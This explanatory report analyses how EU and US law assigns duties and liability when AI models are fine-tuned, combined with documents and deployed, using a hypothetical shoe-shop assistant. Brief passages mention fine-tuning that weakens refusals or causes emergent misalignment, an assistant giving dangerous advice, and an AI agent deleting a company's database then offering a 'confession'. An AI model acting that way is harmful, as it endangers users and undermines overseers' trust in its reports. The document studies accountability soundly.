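A firm above the threshold may still be exempt from the duties if it uses its modified model only internally. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026) explains that this exemption applies only if the internal process is not essential to a product or service for others, the process does not affect people's rights, and the model does not pose systemic risk. A back-office model could therefore lose the exemption if a service for customers came to depend on it.

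### Compute as a measure of changed behaviour

The European Commission calls training compute "an imperfect proxy" for generality and capabilities. It chose compute because a single number reflects both the size of a model and the amount of training data, and because firms can estimate it fairly easily. Making the threshold relative also avoids penalising work on small models, since training a smaller model on the same data takes less compute. The measure suits some of the duties well. The copyright policy and the data summary both concern training data, and a firm that has used a third of the original compute has probably used a great deal of new data.

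The compute used to modify a model is a poor guide to how much its behaviour has changed. Fine-tuning can weaken refusals after a single pass through ordinary data, and fine-tuning on a few thousand flawed answers can cause emergent misalignment. Capabilities can also improve at low cost. Williams and colleagues cite research by Davidson and colleagues in which most of the techniques studied, including fine-tuning, tools and better prompts, raised benchmark scores by more than a fivefold increase in training compute would have. Fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training.

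The one-third rule can therefore give odd results. A firm that continued a model's ordinary training with 40% more compute would become a provider. Another firm might improve the model's benchmark score as much as a fivefold increase in training compute would, at 1% of the cost, and stay below the threshold.

In principle, the European Commission could still treat the second firm as a provider, because the threshold is only an indicator of a significant change. But in its published FAQ, the Commission describes the rule more narrowly, saying that modifiers become providers "only in exceptional circumstances", specifically when they use more than a third of the original compute. Emergent misalignment might not meet the underlying test either, because a model that starts giving malicious advice has not become more general or more capable, and "systemic risk" in the Act concerns only the most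 advanced models.

The main argument for a high threshold is that a lower one would affect many more firms. A threshold low enough to cover the software firm's job would also cover many other routine jobs. Williams and colleagues report that the model-sharing site Hugging Face hosted over 900,000 models, many of them apparently modified versions of others. Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service, which lets customers modify models, grew from more than 1,000 organisations to more than 18,000 during 2023. Legal duties tend to burden small firms most, and some might give up or ignore the rules. Regulators would also need far more staff to check all the firms covered.

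Measuring behaviour directly would also have drawbacks. A firm can calculate its compute before training, but it can test behaviour only afterwards, and the result may depend on the test, as Vishnubhotla and colleagues found.

These are good reasons not to impose all of a provider's duties on everyone who tunes a model. They are weaker reasons to oppose a light duty, such as keeping a short record of the training data and the results of a few safety tests. The software firm would need much of that information anyway to find out why the assistant had given a customer the wrong refund limit.

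### Article 25 and the purpose of a product

Article 25 of the AI Act applies only to high-risk AI systems, and "system" here means a complete product. Some systems are high-risk because of their purpose, which must be on a list covering eight areas, including employment, education and law enforcement. Others are high-risk because they are part of a regulated product, such as a medical device, that needs an independent safety check. The provider of a high-risk system must manage its risks, check the quality of its data, make human oversight possible and show in a conformity assessment that the system meets the Act's requirements.

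Another company becomes the provider if it does any of the following:

- It puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system. As activeMind.legal's *Article 25* shows, a contract can assign the duties differently in this case.
- It substantially modifies a high-risk system that remains high-risk.
- It changes the intended purpose of some other system so that the system becomes high-risk.

Schnurr, writing for the think tank CERRE, gives an example of the third case. A company licenses a general-purpose chat system and builds a recruiting tool on it. The tool sends the model a job description, a batch of CVs and a prewritten prompt, and gets back a ranked shortlist with reasons. The company has not changed the model's weights, but it becomes the provider of a high-risk system because selecting job applicants is a listed high-risk use.

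The shoe shop's assistant isn't high-risk as long as it only answers questions about shoes and returns, no matter how much the software firm tunes it. If the shop then wrote a new prompt and used the same model to rank applicants for sales jobs, it would take on a provider's duties, so under this rule a change to c can matter more than a change to W.

The boundary between deployer and provider is less clear when a company gives all its employees a general assistant and some personnel staff use it to summarise CVs or compare candidates. If such use counted as changing the assistant's purpose, many ordinary deployers would become providers. An agent with access to a company's systems might also start doing high-risk work without anyone deciding that it should. Schnurr considers Article 25 poorly suited to such agents because it is based on the assumption that someone has deliberately changed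 the system's purpose.

### Substantial modification

Under the second trigger, a modification is substantial if the original conformity assessment didn't foresee it and if it either affects compliance with the requirements or changes the purpose that the provider had assessed. Schnurr tests this definition on a retailer that buys an approved system for ranking applicants for entry-level shop jobs:

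| Change | Is it substantial? |
|---|---|
| The retailer also uses the system for promotions, with staff performance data and a new video analysis feature | Probably |
| It uses the system for all its vacancies | Unclear: more people are affected, but the data and functions are the same |
| It retrains the system on the last 12 months of applications | Unclear: the data are of the same kind, but performance may shift between demographic groups |
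| It changes the scoring weights in the vendor's settings | Unclear: the code and training data stay the same, but the risks may not |
| The vendor replaces the underlying language model | It depends on whether the original assessment anticipated this |

The more broadly the first provider describes its planned changes, the more work the initial assessment takes, but the fewer later changes require a new assessment. Schnurr also raises the possibility of periodic reviews to check whether many small updates together amount to a substantial modification.

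The rules are harder still to apply when several systems work together. In another of Schnurr's examples, a hospital uses one system to estimate a patient's risk before surgery. A second system uses that estimate to suggest anaesthetic doses, and a third uses it to set alarm thresholds on the ward. If the first system's vendor recalibrates the estimates, the alarms may become less reliable even though nobody has changed the alarm system. The update may not be substantial for any one system, so it is unclear who should reassess the combination.

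### What the first provider still owes

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, sets out what happens when another company becomes the provider under Article 25. The first provider no longer counts as the provider of that particular system, but it must help the new provider, including by supplying technical documentation, explaining known limitations and failures, and giving access for tests where relevant. It can avoid this duty by clearly stating in advance that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one.

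A separate paragraph requires anyone who supplies an AI model or other component for a high-risk system to agree in writing with the system's provider on the information and help the provider needs. Publicly available open-source tools are exempt, but general-purpose models are not. It is hard to see how the developer of an open model could make such an agreement with every company that downloads it. Schnurr notes that a developer who has ruled out high-risk uses might still have to help under this paragraph.

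The new regulation lets authorities enforce both duties with fines. But the Act doesn't appear to require a modifier to tell the original provider about a change, so the original provider may not learn that it has a successor until the modifier asks for help.

None of Article 25 applies yet. The same regulation postponed the start from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the listed purposes, such as recruitment, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for regulated products. Cooley explains that this was because the technical standards companies needed to show compliance were not ready. A system already on the market when the rules start to apply is generally exempt until its design changes significantly. A recruiting tool launched in November 2027 could therefore avoid the rules for years, but a major redesign in 2028 would make it subject to them. Systems intended for public authorities must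 comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design has not changed significantly.

### Three policy options

Williams and colleagues, who wrote before the Commission set its one-third threshold, compare three ways for governments to deal with risky modifications:

| Option | Possible measures | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Regulate modifiers | Make them register, update documentation, test the modified model, restore lost safeguards and report incidents | Many small firms would face new costs, and some lack the access or information to find the risks |
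| Regulate the original developers | Make them test how modifications could increase risk, vet customers, and monitor or limit fine-tuning | Developers can't foresee every modification, and the regulator may be unable to act against the modifier |
| Add no new regulation | Clarify how existing liability law applies, or publish voluntary guidance | Modifiers may have too little reason to prevent harm |

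Ideally, a law would regulate a modifier only if the modification has raised risk to an unacceptable level (or is likely enough to do so) and duties on the modifier would meaningfully reduce that risk. The law could approximate this with specific criteria, such as the number of employees or the compute used, or with a general one, such as whether the modifier has reason to believe that the change is dangerous. Specific criteria are easier to apply, but general ones need fewer updates as techniques change. General criteria also leave firms less sure whether the law covers them.

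The second option builds on developers' control over hosted models. One suggested limit would stop customers from fine-tuning with more than 10% of the original compute unless the developer made extra checks. This limit would miss most of the side effects researchers have measured, because their experiments used far less compute. For open weights, the useful measures have to come before release. The developer could fine-tune its own model to see how dangerous it becomes, and leave a safety margin for what others are likely to do.

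The third option keeps the law simple, and liability can cover risks that nobody thought to write into a regulation. But courts usually act only after someone has been harmed.

Williams and colleagues recommend that governments issue voluntary guidance and that any rules for original developers include measures against risky modifications. They also recommend that governments monitor what modifiers do and be ready to impose targeted duties if modifiers can still raise risks to an unacceptable level. This approach avoids burdening thousands of small firms now, but it relies on regulators noticing a dangerous modification in time, and without registration or reporting they may have little information.

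### Fine-tuning under US state laws

US states also differ in whether their rules depend on the developer's size, the system's purpose or whether the system has been modified. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers of frontier models, defined as those trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Later fine-tuning counts towards that total. But a frontier developer is someone who has used, or intends to use, that much computing power, so a small firm doesn't become one by fine-tuning a model that another company trained. The software firm's fine-tuning would use about 200 million times less computing power than the threshold. A frontier developer that substantially modifies its own model must publish a new transparency report when it releases the modified version.

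New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It will require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). That threshold excludes most firms that fine-tune models for others.

Colorado's Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024 was closer to Article 25, because it covered systems that make or strongly influence important decisions, such as those on jobs, loans and housing. It treated anyone who intentionally and substantially modified an AI system as a developer. Legislators have revised the act since, first to postpone its start from February to June 2026, so the 2024 wording may not reflect a modifier's current duties.

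California's AB 2013 is the most likely of these laws to apply to an ordinary modifier, because it has no threshold for compute or revenue. Since January 2026, developers of generative AI systems available to the public in California have had to post a summary of their training data online. Anyone who substantially modifies such a system for public use counts as a developer, and substantial modification includes fine-tuning that materially changes how the system works or performs. If Californians can use the shoe shop's assistant, the software firm may therefore have to describe the old chats it used for training, even though the fine-tuning would be tens of thousands of times too small to meet the EU's one-third rule. The California law would not require the firm to test whether the tuned model still refuses harmful requests.

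## How a harmful output is traced to its cause, and who is liable

The duties to document and test a model apply whether or not anyone gets hurt. After an injury, the victim needs to know what caused the harmful answer and who has to pay for the damage.

Suppose a customer asks the shoe shop's AI assistant how to waterproof her boots. It tells her to spray them in the bathroom with the door closed, and the fumes put her in hospital. The developer's base weights, the software firm's adapter and the shop's documents all contributed to the answer, and no company has a record of all three.

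### What a replay needs

A replay runs the system again under the same conditions to see whether it gives the same answer. For that, someone must have saved everything that could have affected the original:

| What to record | Why it matters | Who usually has it |
|---|---|---|
| Version of the base weights, and any rounding | One model name can refer to several sets of weights, and rounding brought censorship back in R1 1776 | Whoever runs the model |
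| Adapter | A retrained adapter can answer differently | Software firm |
| System prompt, with any instructions above it | Three lines changed Grok's behaviour | Shop, and the host for instructions the shop can't see |
| Retrieved passages, in order | An employee may edit the page the next day | Shop |
| Tool requests and results | The order database changes all the time | Shop |
| Customer's messages and saved notes | They are part of the context | Shop |
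| Sampling rule, filters and the software around the model | They affect what the customer sees | Shop or host |

A hash, a short code computed from the whole file, is enough to identify the version of a large file such as the weights. Changing a single weight changes the hash, so two companies can check that they have the same file without exchanging it. Somebody must still have the file itself to rerun the model. The shop has to save the text of the documents the model received, because a link may later lead to a different text.

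Even with a complete record, rerunning the model may not reproduce the answer word for word. If the sampling rule involves chance, the software needs the same random numbers, which it can regenerate from a saved starting number called a seed. Computers also round as they add, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. On a busy server, that order can depend on the other requests it is handling, and a tiny difference in the total can change which of two almost equally likely tokens the model picks.

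Investigators can replay the conversation many times and count the harmful answers, then remove one part, such as the adapter, and count again. Asking the assistant why it gave the advice is much less useful, because its explanation would be newly generated text, like the "confession" after the deletion of PocketOS's database.

Sometimes a harmful output can't be replayed. A developer has no logs to examine if its model runs on an isolated network, and customers can't rerun a model once its host has retired it.

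### A test with invented figures

Suppose an investigator wants to know how much the adapter and the documents each contribute to dangerous advice. The investigator puts the same set of product-care questions to four versions of the assistant, with 1,000 runs each. All the figures here are invented:

| Version | Harmful answers per 1,000 runs |
|---|---|
| Base model | 3 |
| Base model with the shop's documents | 20 |
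| Base model with the software firm's adapter | 25 |
| Base model with both | 120 |

The documents alone add 17 harmful answers and the adapter alone adds 22. If their effects simply added up, the full assistant would give 3 + 17 + 22 = 42. It gives 120, so the combination accounts for another 78:

120 − 20 − 25 + 3 = 78

Two-thirds of the 117 harmful answers beyond the base model's three therefore arise only when the documents and the adapter are both present. If the software firm tested its adapter without the shop's documents, and the shop tested its documents on the base model, neither would find these answers, and both could honestly report a small increase in risk.

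Such an interaction could arise if the software firm trained the adapter on chats in which staff always gave a confident answer, and the shop's documents included a leaflet that recommends the spray but leaves out the safety warning. With the leaflet but no adapter, the model might have added a warning or sent the customer to the label on the can. It might not have mentioned the spray at all if the leaflet had been missing.

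These counts vary by chance, and if the runs are independent, the variance of each is about np(1 − p), where n is the number of runs and p is the rate of harmful answers. The variances of all four counts add up to about 153, so the standard deviation of the combined effect is √153, or about 12. The effect is therefore probably between about 54 and 102. This uncertainty is too small to explain the interaction, but large enough to make a very precise split between the two companies meaningless.

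### Splitting the combined effect

The usual way to divide such a total is the Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 for sharing the gains of cooperation. It averages what each part adds over every order in which the parts could have arrived:

| Order | Added by the adapter | Added by the documents |
|---|---|---|
| Adapter first | 25 − 3 = 22 | 120 − 25 = 95 |
| Documents first | 120 − 20 = 100 | 20 − 3 = 17 |
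| Average | 61 | 56 |

The averages add up to 117. The adapter gets its own 22 plus half of the 78, and the documents get their own 17 plus the other half. The method splits the 78 equally by convention. The four counts don't show that either side contributed more to the interaction.

The method also requires many more runs as the number of parts grows. With n parts that can each be present or absent, the investigator needs 2ⁿ versions. Testing an adapter, documents, a system prompt, two tools and a filter takes 64 versions, or 64,000 runs if each version is run 1,000 times.

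The result also depends on which components are included in the split. This split takes the base model as the starting point, so the developer is responsible for at most three harmful answers. If the same adapter and documents gave only 40 harmful answers on another developer's model, the choice of base model would matter a great deal, but the two-way split would still give it no share of the 117.

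### Causation and fault

A court usually asks whether the harm would have happened without a party's contribution. Removing the adapter cuts harmful answers from 120 to 20 (83%), and removing the documents cuts them to 25 (79%). A typical harmful answer would therefore probably not have occurred without the adapter, and probably not without the documents either. Each company could be a cause of the same injury, even though the Shapley split gives neither much more than half.

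These are averages over many questions. For the customer in hospital, the investigator would have to replay her own conversation in all four versions.

Fault depends on what each company knew or should have known, what it promised and what precautions it could reasonably have taken. If the software firm had warned the shop to retest the assistant after adding documents, and the shop had ignored the warning, most of the fault might be the shop's, even though its documents account for only 56 of the 117. The firm might bear most of the fault if it had hidden bad test results.

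A part can contribute to harm without anyone being at fault. In the experiments by An and colleagues, harmless Wikipedia paragraphs preceded most of the unsafe answers. A replay would attribute a large share of the harm to such documents, even though their publisher did nothing wrong.

### Auditing the whole chain

In 1980 the political theorist Dennis Thompson described the "problem of many hands", the difficulty of finding one person responsible for a result when many contributed to the decision. Hopkins, Cen and colleagues (2025) describe a technical version of the problem in *AI Supply Chains*. They draw the chain as a graph in which each point is a dataset or model, and an arrow from one point to another means the first was used to make the second. Different combinations of parts can produce a final model with the same behaviour, so someone who has only the final model can't work backward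 to the part that caused a fault.

A company also tends to know its direct suppliers but not those suppliers' own suppliers. In one example from Hopkins and colleagues, a firm fine-tunes a model without knowing that its dataset overlaps with the base model's training data. The tuned model may then be overconfident on the subjects that the two datasets share, and the firm has no reason to check for this. The researchers also found that explanations become less faithful as a supply chain grows longer and wider, because each company has to build its explanation on its suppliers' explanations.

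Neumann and Singh argue that current audits miss these interactions. Some audits test a model or a single component on its own, so they can't detect effects that appear only when components are combined. Others test the finished product and may detect a harmful effect without showing which parts produced it. Neumann and Singh propose auditing the "cascade", or how each component's output affects the next.

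They illustrate this with an imaginary support chatbot for a company's employees. An employee writes, "I'm feeling overwhelmed." A database adds the person's recent messages about deadlines and late nights, and an outside service classifies the case as a mental health crisis. The chatbot's model then receives a crisis plan and responds accordingly. The company ends up with a formal report on an employee who was briefly stressed, even though each component may have worked as its maker intended.

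To audit such a chain, the companies would have to record what passes between components and test different configurations together, as in the shoe shop example. But Neumann and Singh warn that revealing safety instructions could help attackers get around them, and suggest disclosing some details only to selected people. Agents make the chain less predictable because they may choose tools or outside services while they work. The paper sets out a direction for research and doesn't test an audit method, so it can't show how many faults such audits would find or what they would cost.

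### A deployer pays for its chatbot's mistake

A customer doesn't always need to trace the cause of a harmful output to hold a company liable for it. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a tribunal in British Columbia held the airline liable for wrong information from the chatbot on its website.

Jake Moffatt asked Air Canada's chatbot about reduced fares for people travelling after a death in the family. It replied that customers could apply for the reduction within 90 days of buying a ticket, but the airline didn't allow applications after the trip, as stated on another page of its website. Moffatt bought the tickets, flew to a grandmother's funeral and applied, but Air Canada refused to refund the difference.

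Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called that "a remarkable submission". It held that the airline was responsible for everything on its website, including the chatbot, and that customers didn't have to check one part of the site against another. The tribunal found that Air Canada hadn't taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and awarded Moffatt about 812 Canadian dollars, including interest and fees.

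The legal ground was negligent misrepresentation, which means carelessly giving false information to someone who reasonably relies on it. Moffatt had a screenshot of the answer and didn't need to show which document or model had produced it. The same reasoning would help the shoe shop's customer who relied on a promise that she had 60 days to return her boots.

The decision has limited weight as a precedent. The tribunal handles small claims, and its decisions don't bind other courts. Air Canada gave it no information about how the chatbot worked, and no supplier took part in the case, so the tribunal didn't have to decide whether a developer or modifier should share the cost.

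### A claim against a supplier

A Florida case came closer to that question. Sewell Setzer III, aged 14, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of talking to chatbots on the app Character.AI. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the app's maker, Character Technologies, along with its two founders and Google, where the founders had earlier worked as engineers and developed a language model, LaMDA.

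In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), Google argued that it had neither made nor distributed the app. On 21 May, the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida let the claim against it proceed. Under Florida law, a component's maker can be liable if the component itself is defective and causes the harm. The maker can also be liable if it substantially takes part in integrating the component into a product, and the integration makes the product defective and causes the harm.

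The court drew a line that matters for developers of open models. Google would not have supplied a component if Character Technologies had only used technology similar to what Google had made public. But Garcia alleged much more:

- Google had invented and first built the model behind the app.
- It had contributed intellectual property and AI technology to the app's design.
- It had supplied computing services adapted to Character Technologies' needs, without which the app could not have existed.

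The court also allowed a claim that Google had aided the app maker's wrongdoing, which requires actual knowledge of that wrongdoing. Garcia alleged that Google's researchers had warned of the dangers of its models. At this stage a court assumes the plaintiff's factual allegations are true and decides only whether they could support a claim. Google disputed the allegations, telling Law360 that it "did not create, design, or manage" the app or any component of it (*Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*).

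Garcia had reached a settlement with Character Technologies, its founders and Google, according to a filing of 7 January 2026 reported by Duffy in *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms*, so no court will decide who was right in this case. The court dismissed the case and gave the parties 90 days to finalise the agreement or, with good cause, reopen the case, as JURIST reports in *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide*.

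The order nevertheless suggests which suppliers are most exposed to liability. A developer that helps a customer tune a model and runs it on computers set up for that customer resembles Google as described in Garcia's allegations. A developer that publishes weights and has no contact with the modifier takes no part in integration, so a plaintiff would probably have to show that the weights themselves were defective. The court's remark about similar public technology offers such a developer only partial protection, because a modifier who downloads the weights uses the developer's actual component rather than merely similar technology.

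### The EU's new product liability rules

The European Union's Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853*, makes manufacturers pay for damage from defective products even if they weren't careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. The directive covers products placed on the market or put into service from 9 December 2026, and a 1985 law still covers older ones.

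Member states have to write the directive into national law by the same date, and many are behind. In late summer, Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) listed Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania as finished and twelve countries as having drafts. Austria published its draft only on 23 October, and its government had not sent a bill to parliament when Wolf Theiss updated its *EU Product Liability Directive Tracker 2026* (2026) in November. Because a directive generally binds companies only through national law, a customer in a country that misses the deadline may at first have to rely on older rules.

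Software now counts as a product under the European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024), whether it runs on the customer's device or in the cloud. The directive's recitals, which explain its purpose, say that courts should treat the provider of an AI system as a manufacturer, but that information is not a product. The shop might therefore argue that the customer with the waterproofing spray was hurt by bad information, not by bad software. In 2021, the EU's Court of Justice held that a dangerously wrong health tip did not make the newspaper that printed it a defective product. The customer would reply that the assistant is a program, and that a safe one would not have generated the advice. Courts have yet to decide which argument wins under the new rules.

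Under the directive, only people can claim compensation, not companies, and only for death, physical or medically recognised psychological injury, damage to property, or the loss of data not used for professional purposes. The hospital case could qualify, but the customer who was refused a refund for the boots could not claim, because he or she lost only money. PocketOS could not have claimed for its deleted database either. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) says the same limit applies to financial agents, so a firm that sells one under its own brand is liable for harm to people but not for money the agent loses. JPMorgan makes customers bear such losses. Other laws, such as contract and negligence law, still apply to these cases.

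### Control and modification

Several companies can be liable for the same injury under the directive:

| Company | Why it could be liable | A defence it could try |
|---|---|---|
| Shop | It had the assistant built and put its name on it | The defect arose after release, unless it came from software within the shop's control |
| Developer | Its model was defective and made the assistant defective | The assistant's design or the shop's instructions caused the defect |
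| Software firm | Its adapter was a defective component, or it substantially modified the model | The defect is in a part of the model that its modification did not affect |

Liability under the directive depends largely on the "manufacturer's control". A company controls a component or a change if it adds the component or makes the change itself, or authorises or consents to someone else doing so. It also keeps control of a product for as long as it can supply updates. A developer that hosts a model and can replace it at any time therefore can't escape liability just because a defect in its software appeared after release.

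A developer's control is less clear once it has handed over the weights. If the model runs on an isolated network, the developer can supply a new version but can't install it. Under the recitals of the European Union's directive, a manufacturer should not be liable for a missing safety update if supplying or installing it is beyond the manufacturer's control, for example because the product's owner didn't install it. The developer of an open model can publish a better version, but the directive doesn't specify whether publishing it counts as being able to supply updates to people the developer has never dealt with.

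Anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control, and then supplies it or puts it into service, becomes a manufacturer too. Where product safety law sets no threshold, a modification is substantial if it changes the product's original performance, purpose or type in a way the first manufacturer's risk assessment didn't foresee, and also creates a new hazard, changes the existing one or increases the risk. Unlike the AI Act's one-third rule for models, this test doesn't depend on how much computing power the modification uses, so a short fine-tuning job that weakens refusals could meet it.

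If an open model's licence lets anyone modify the weights, and that permission counts as consent, every modification is within the developer's control. The developer could then be liable for defects it never saw, and the modifier might avoid becoming a manufacturer. Under the recitals, merely making an integration technically possible, or not forbidding a component, isn't consent, but they don't cover a licence that expressly permits modification. Free and open-source software is exempt if its maker supplies it outside commercial activity, but a company that builds such software into a commercial product is liable for defects in the software.

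The software firm's defence in the table works better for machines than for neural networks. A firm that replaces a car's brakes can show that the steering failed. An adapter can change the effective weights throughout a model, so the software firm may not be able to point to an unaffected part. Its best evidence is a replay without the adapter. If the dangerous advice comes up just as often, the adapter probably didn't cause it.

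### Evidence and proof

The claimant has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but the directive makes this easier. Once the claimant has presented enough evidence to make the claim plausible, the court can order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence. If the defendant doesn't comply, the court presumes that the product was defective. It makes the same presumption after an obvious malfunction, or if the product didn't comply with a safety rule meant to prevent this kind of damage.

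A court must also presume a defect, a causal link or both if technical complexity makes them excessively difficult to prove and the claimant shows that they are likely. According to the recitals, a claimant in an AI case doesn't have to explain how the system works or why its workings make the case hard to prove. The defendant can try to rebut any of these presumptions, for example with a replay.

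Disclosure covers only evidence that the defendant has. If the customer sues only the shop, they may be unable to obtain the software firm's training data, because the directive leaves disclosure by third parties to national law. A shop that never saved the retrieved passages cannot disclose them. Missing logs lead to a presumption of defect only if the law required the product to keep them, and the AI Act's logging rules for high-risk systems won't cover an assistant that answers questions about shoes. Keeping no records is still risky for the shop, because it would have little evidence to rebut a presumption or show that a supplier was at fault.

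People can also sue long after a system has changed. They have three years from when they learn of the damage, the defect and who is responsible, usually within an overall limit of ten years. Few companies are likely to keep an old adapter running that long, but they could store the file.

A manufacturer can escape liability if the most advanced knowledge available at the time would not have revealed the defect. Member states may restrict this defence, and Reed Smith reports that Finland will continue to exclude it. The software firm would gain little from saying it had never heard that fine-tuning can weaken refusals, because the test is what experts knew, and Qi and colleagues published that finding in 2023.

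When several companies are liable, the customer can claim the whole amount from any of them. The company that pays can then try to recover part of it from the others under national law. If her losses were €11,700 and a court used the invented Shapley split, the software firm would bear €6,100 and the shop €5,600. A court could equally divide the sum by fault. If the software firm had gone bankrupt, the shop would bear all of it.

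A contract between the companies can't limit what they owe the customer, but it can affect how they divide the cost among themselves. For example, the shop may agree not to seek to recover anything from a small software firm. This protects the firm from one large claim that could ruin it, but also weakens its incentive to test its adapters.

### California's rule on autonomous AI

California has banned an argument much like the one the tribunal rejected in Moffatt's case. Under AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system can't argue in its defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously. This rule covers the developer, the software firm and the shop.

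AB 316 doesn't make any of them automatically liable. The injured person still has to prove a claim such as negligence, and defendants can still argue that they didn't cause the harm, that nobody could have foreseen it or that someone else was more at fault. The shop couldn't defend itself by saying that its assistant had decided by itself to recommend the bathroom, but it could blame the software firm's adapter. When companies blame one another in this way, records and replays may determine which of them succeeds.

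### The developer as the one who pays

The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive in 2022 and withdrew it in 2025. In October 2026, Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for new AI liability rules. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* that the Green member Kim van Sparrentak compared AI to an exploding phone charger, for which everyone would hold the manufacturer liable.

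There are good reasons to start with the developer when assigning liability. It knows the base model best, and improvements it makes before release benefit every product built on the model. It can often afford to pay damages, whereas a small modifier may not be able to. Developers also know that others will adapt their models, so they can't claim that every adaptation was unforeseen.

But a charger usually reaches the customer as the manufacturer made it, whereas other people may have modified a model before it reaches the user. In the invented test, the base model gave three harmful answers per 1,000 and the finished assistant gave 120. A developer held liable for all 120 might stop publishing weights, since it can neither inspect nor undo other people's changes. This argument is strongest for unusual modifications, because the developer could have tested whether routine fine-tuning on harmless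 data removes a safeguard.

Arba Kokalari, a centre-right member of the Parliament, objects that the AI Act already provides a full set of rules. But the act works mainly through duties and fines, and fines don't compensate victims. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026), Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute says several members worry that people and European businesses aren't fully protected when large AI companies' experiments cause harm. The Product Liability Directive fills part of that gap for people, but it doesn't compensate businesses.

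### The case for the modifier and the deployer

The modifier chose the training data and is often the only party that has seen it. The modifier can also compare the model before and after fine-tuning, and is paid for the change. If modifiers never had to pay for the harm they caused, careful ones would have higher costs than careless ones and no advantage in return.

The software firm's best reply, as the modifier, is that it can't test the adapter with documents it doesn't have. It may never see the documents the shop adds next month, and 78 of the 117 extra harmful answers appear only with those documents. It also didn't build the base model, whose refusals ordinary training can weaken. The reply fails if the firm knew the shop would add documents and could have tested the adapter with a realistic sample.

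The deployer is the only party that puts the whole assistant together, so it can test the combination. It also earns money from the service, can switch it off and is the company the customer knows. Making the deployer pay spares the customer, as it did Moffatt, from finding out who built what.

A small shop, however, can't inspect a model's weights and may have chosen its supplier because that supplier promised a safe product. If the shop always had to bear the whole cost of the harm, the companies with the most technical knowledge would have less reason to prevent it. The shop can pay the customer first and then recover money from its suppliers, but only if its contracts allow it, the suppliers are solvent and the evidence still exists. Before the assistant goes live, the shop can require the software firm to keep a copy of every adapter and the data used to train it for ten years.
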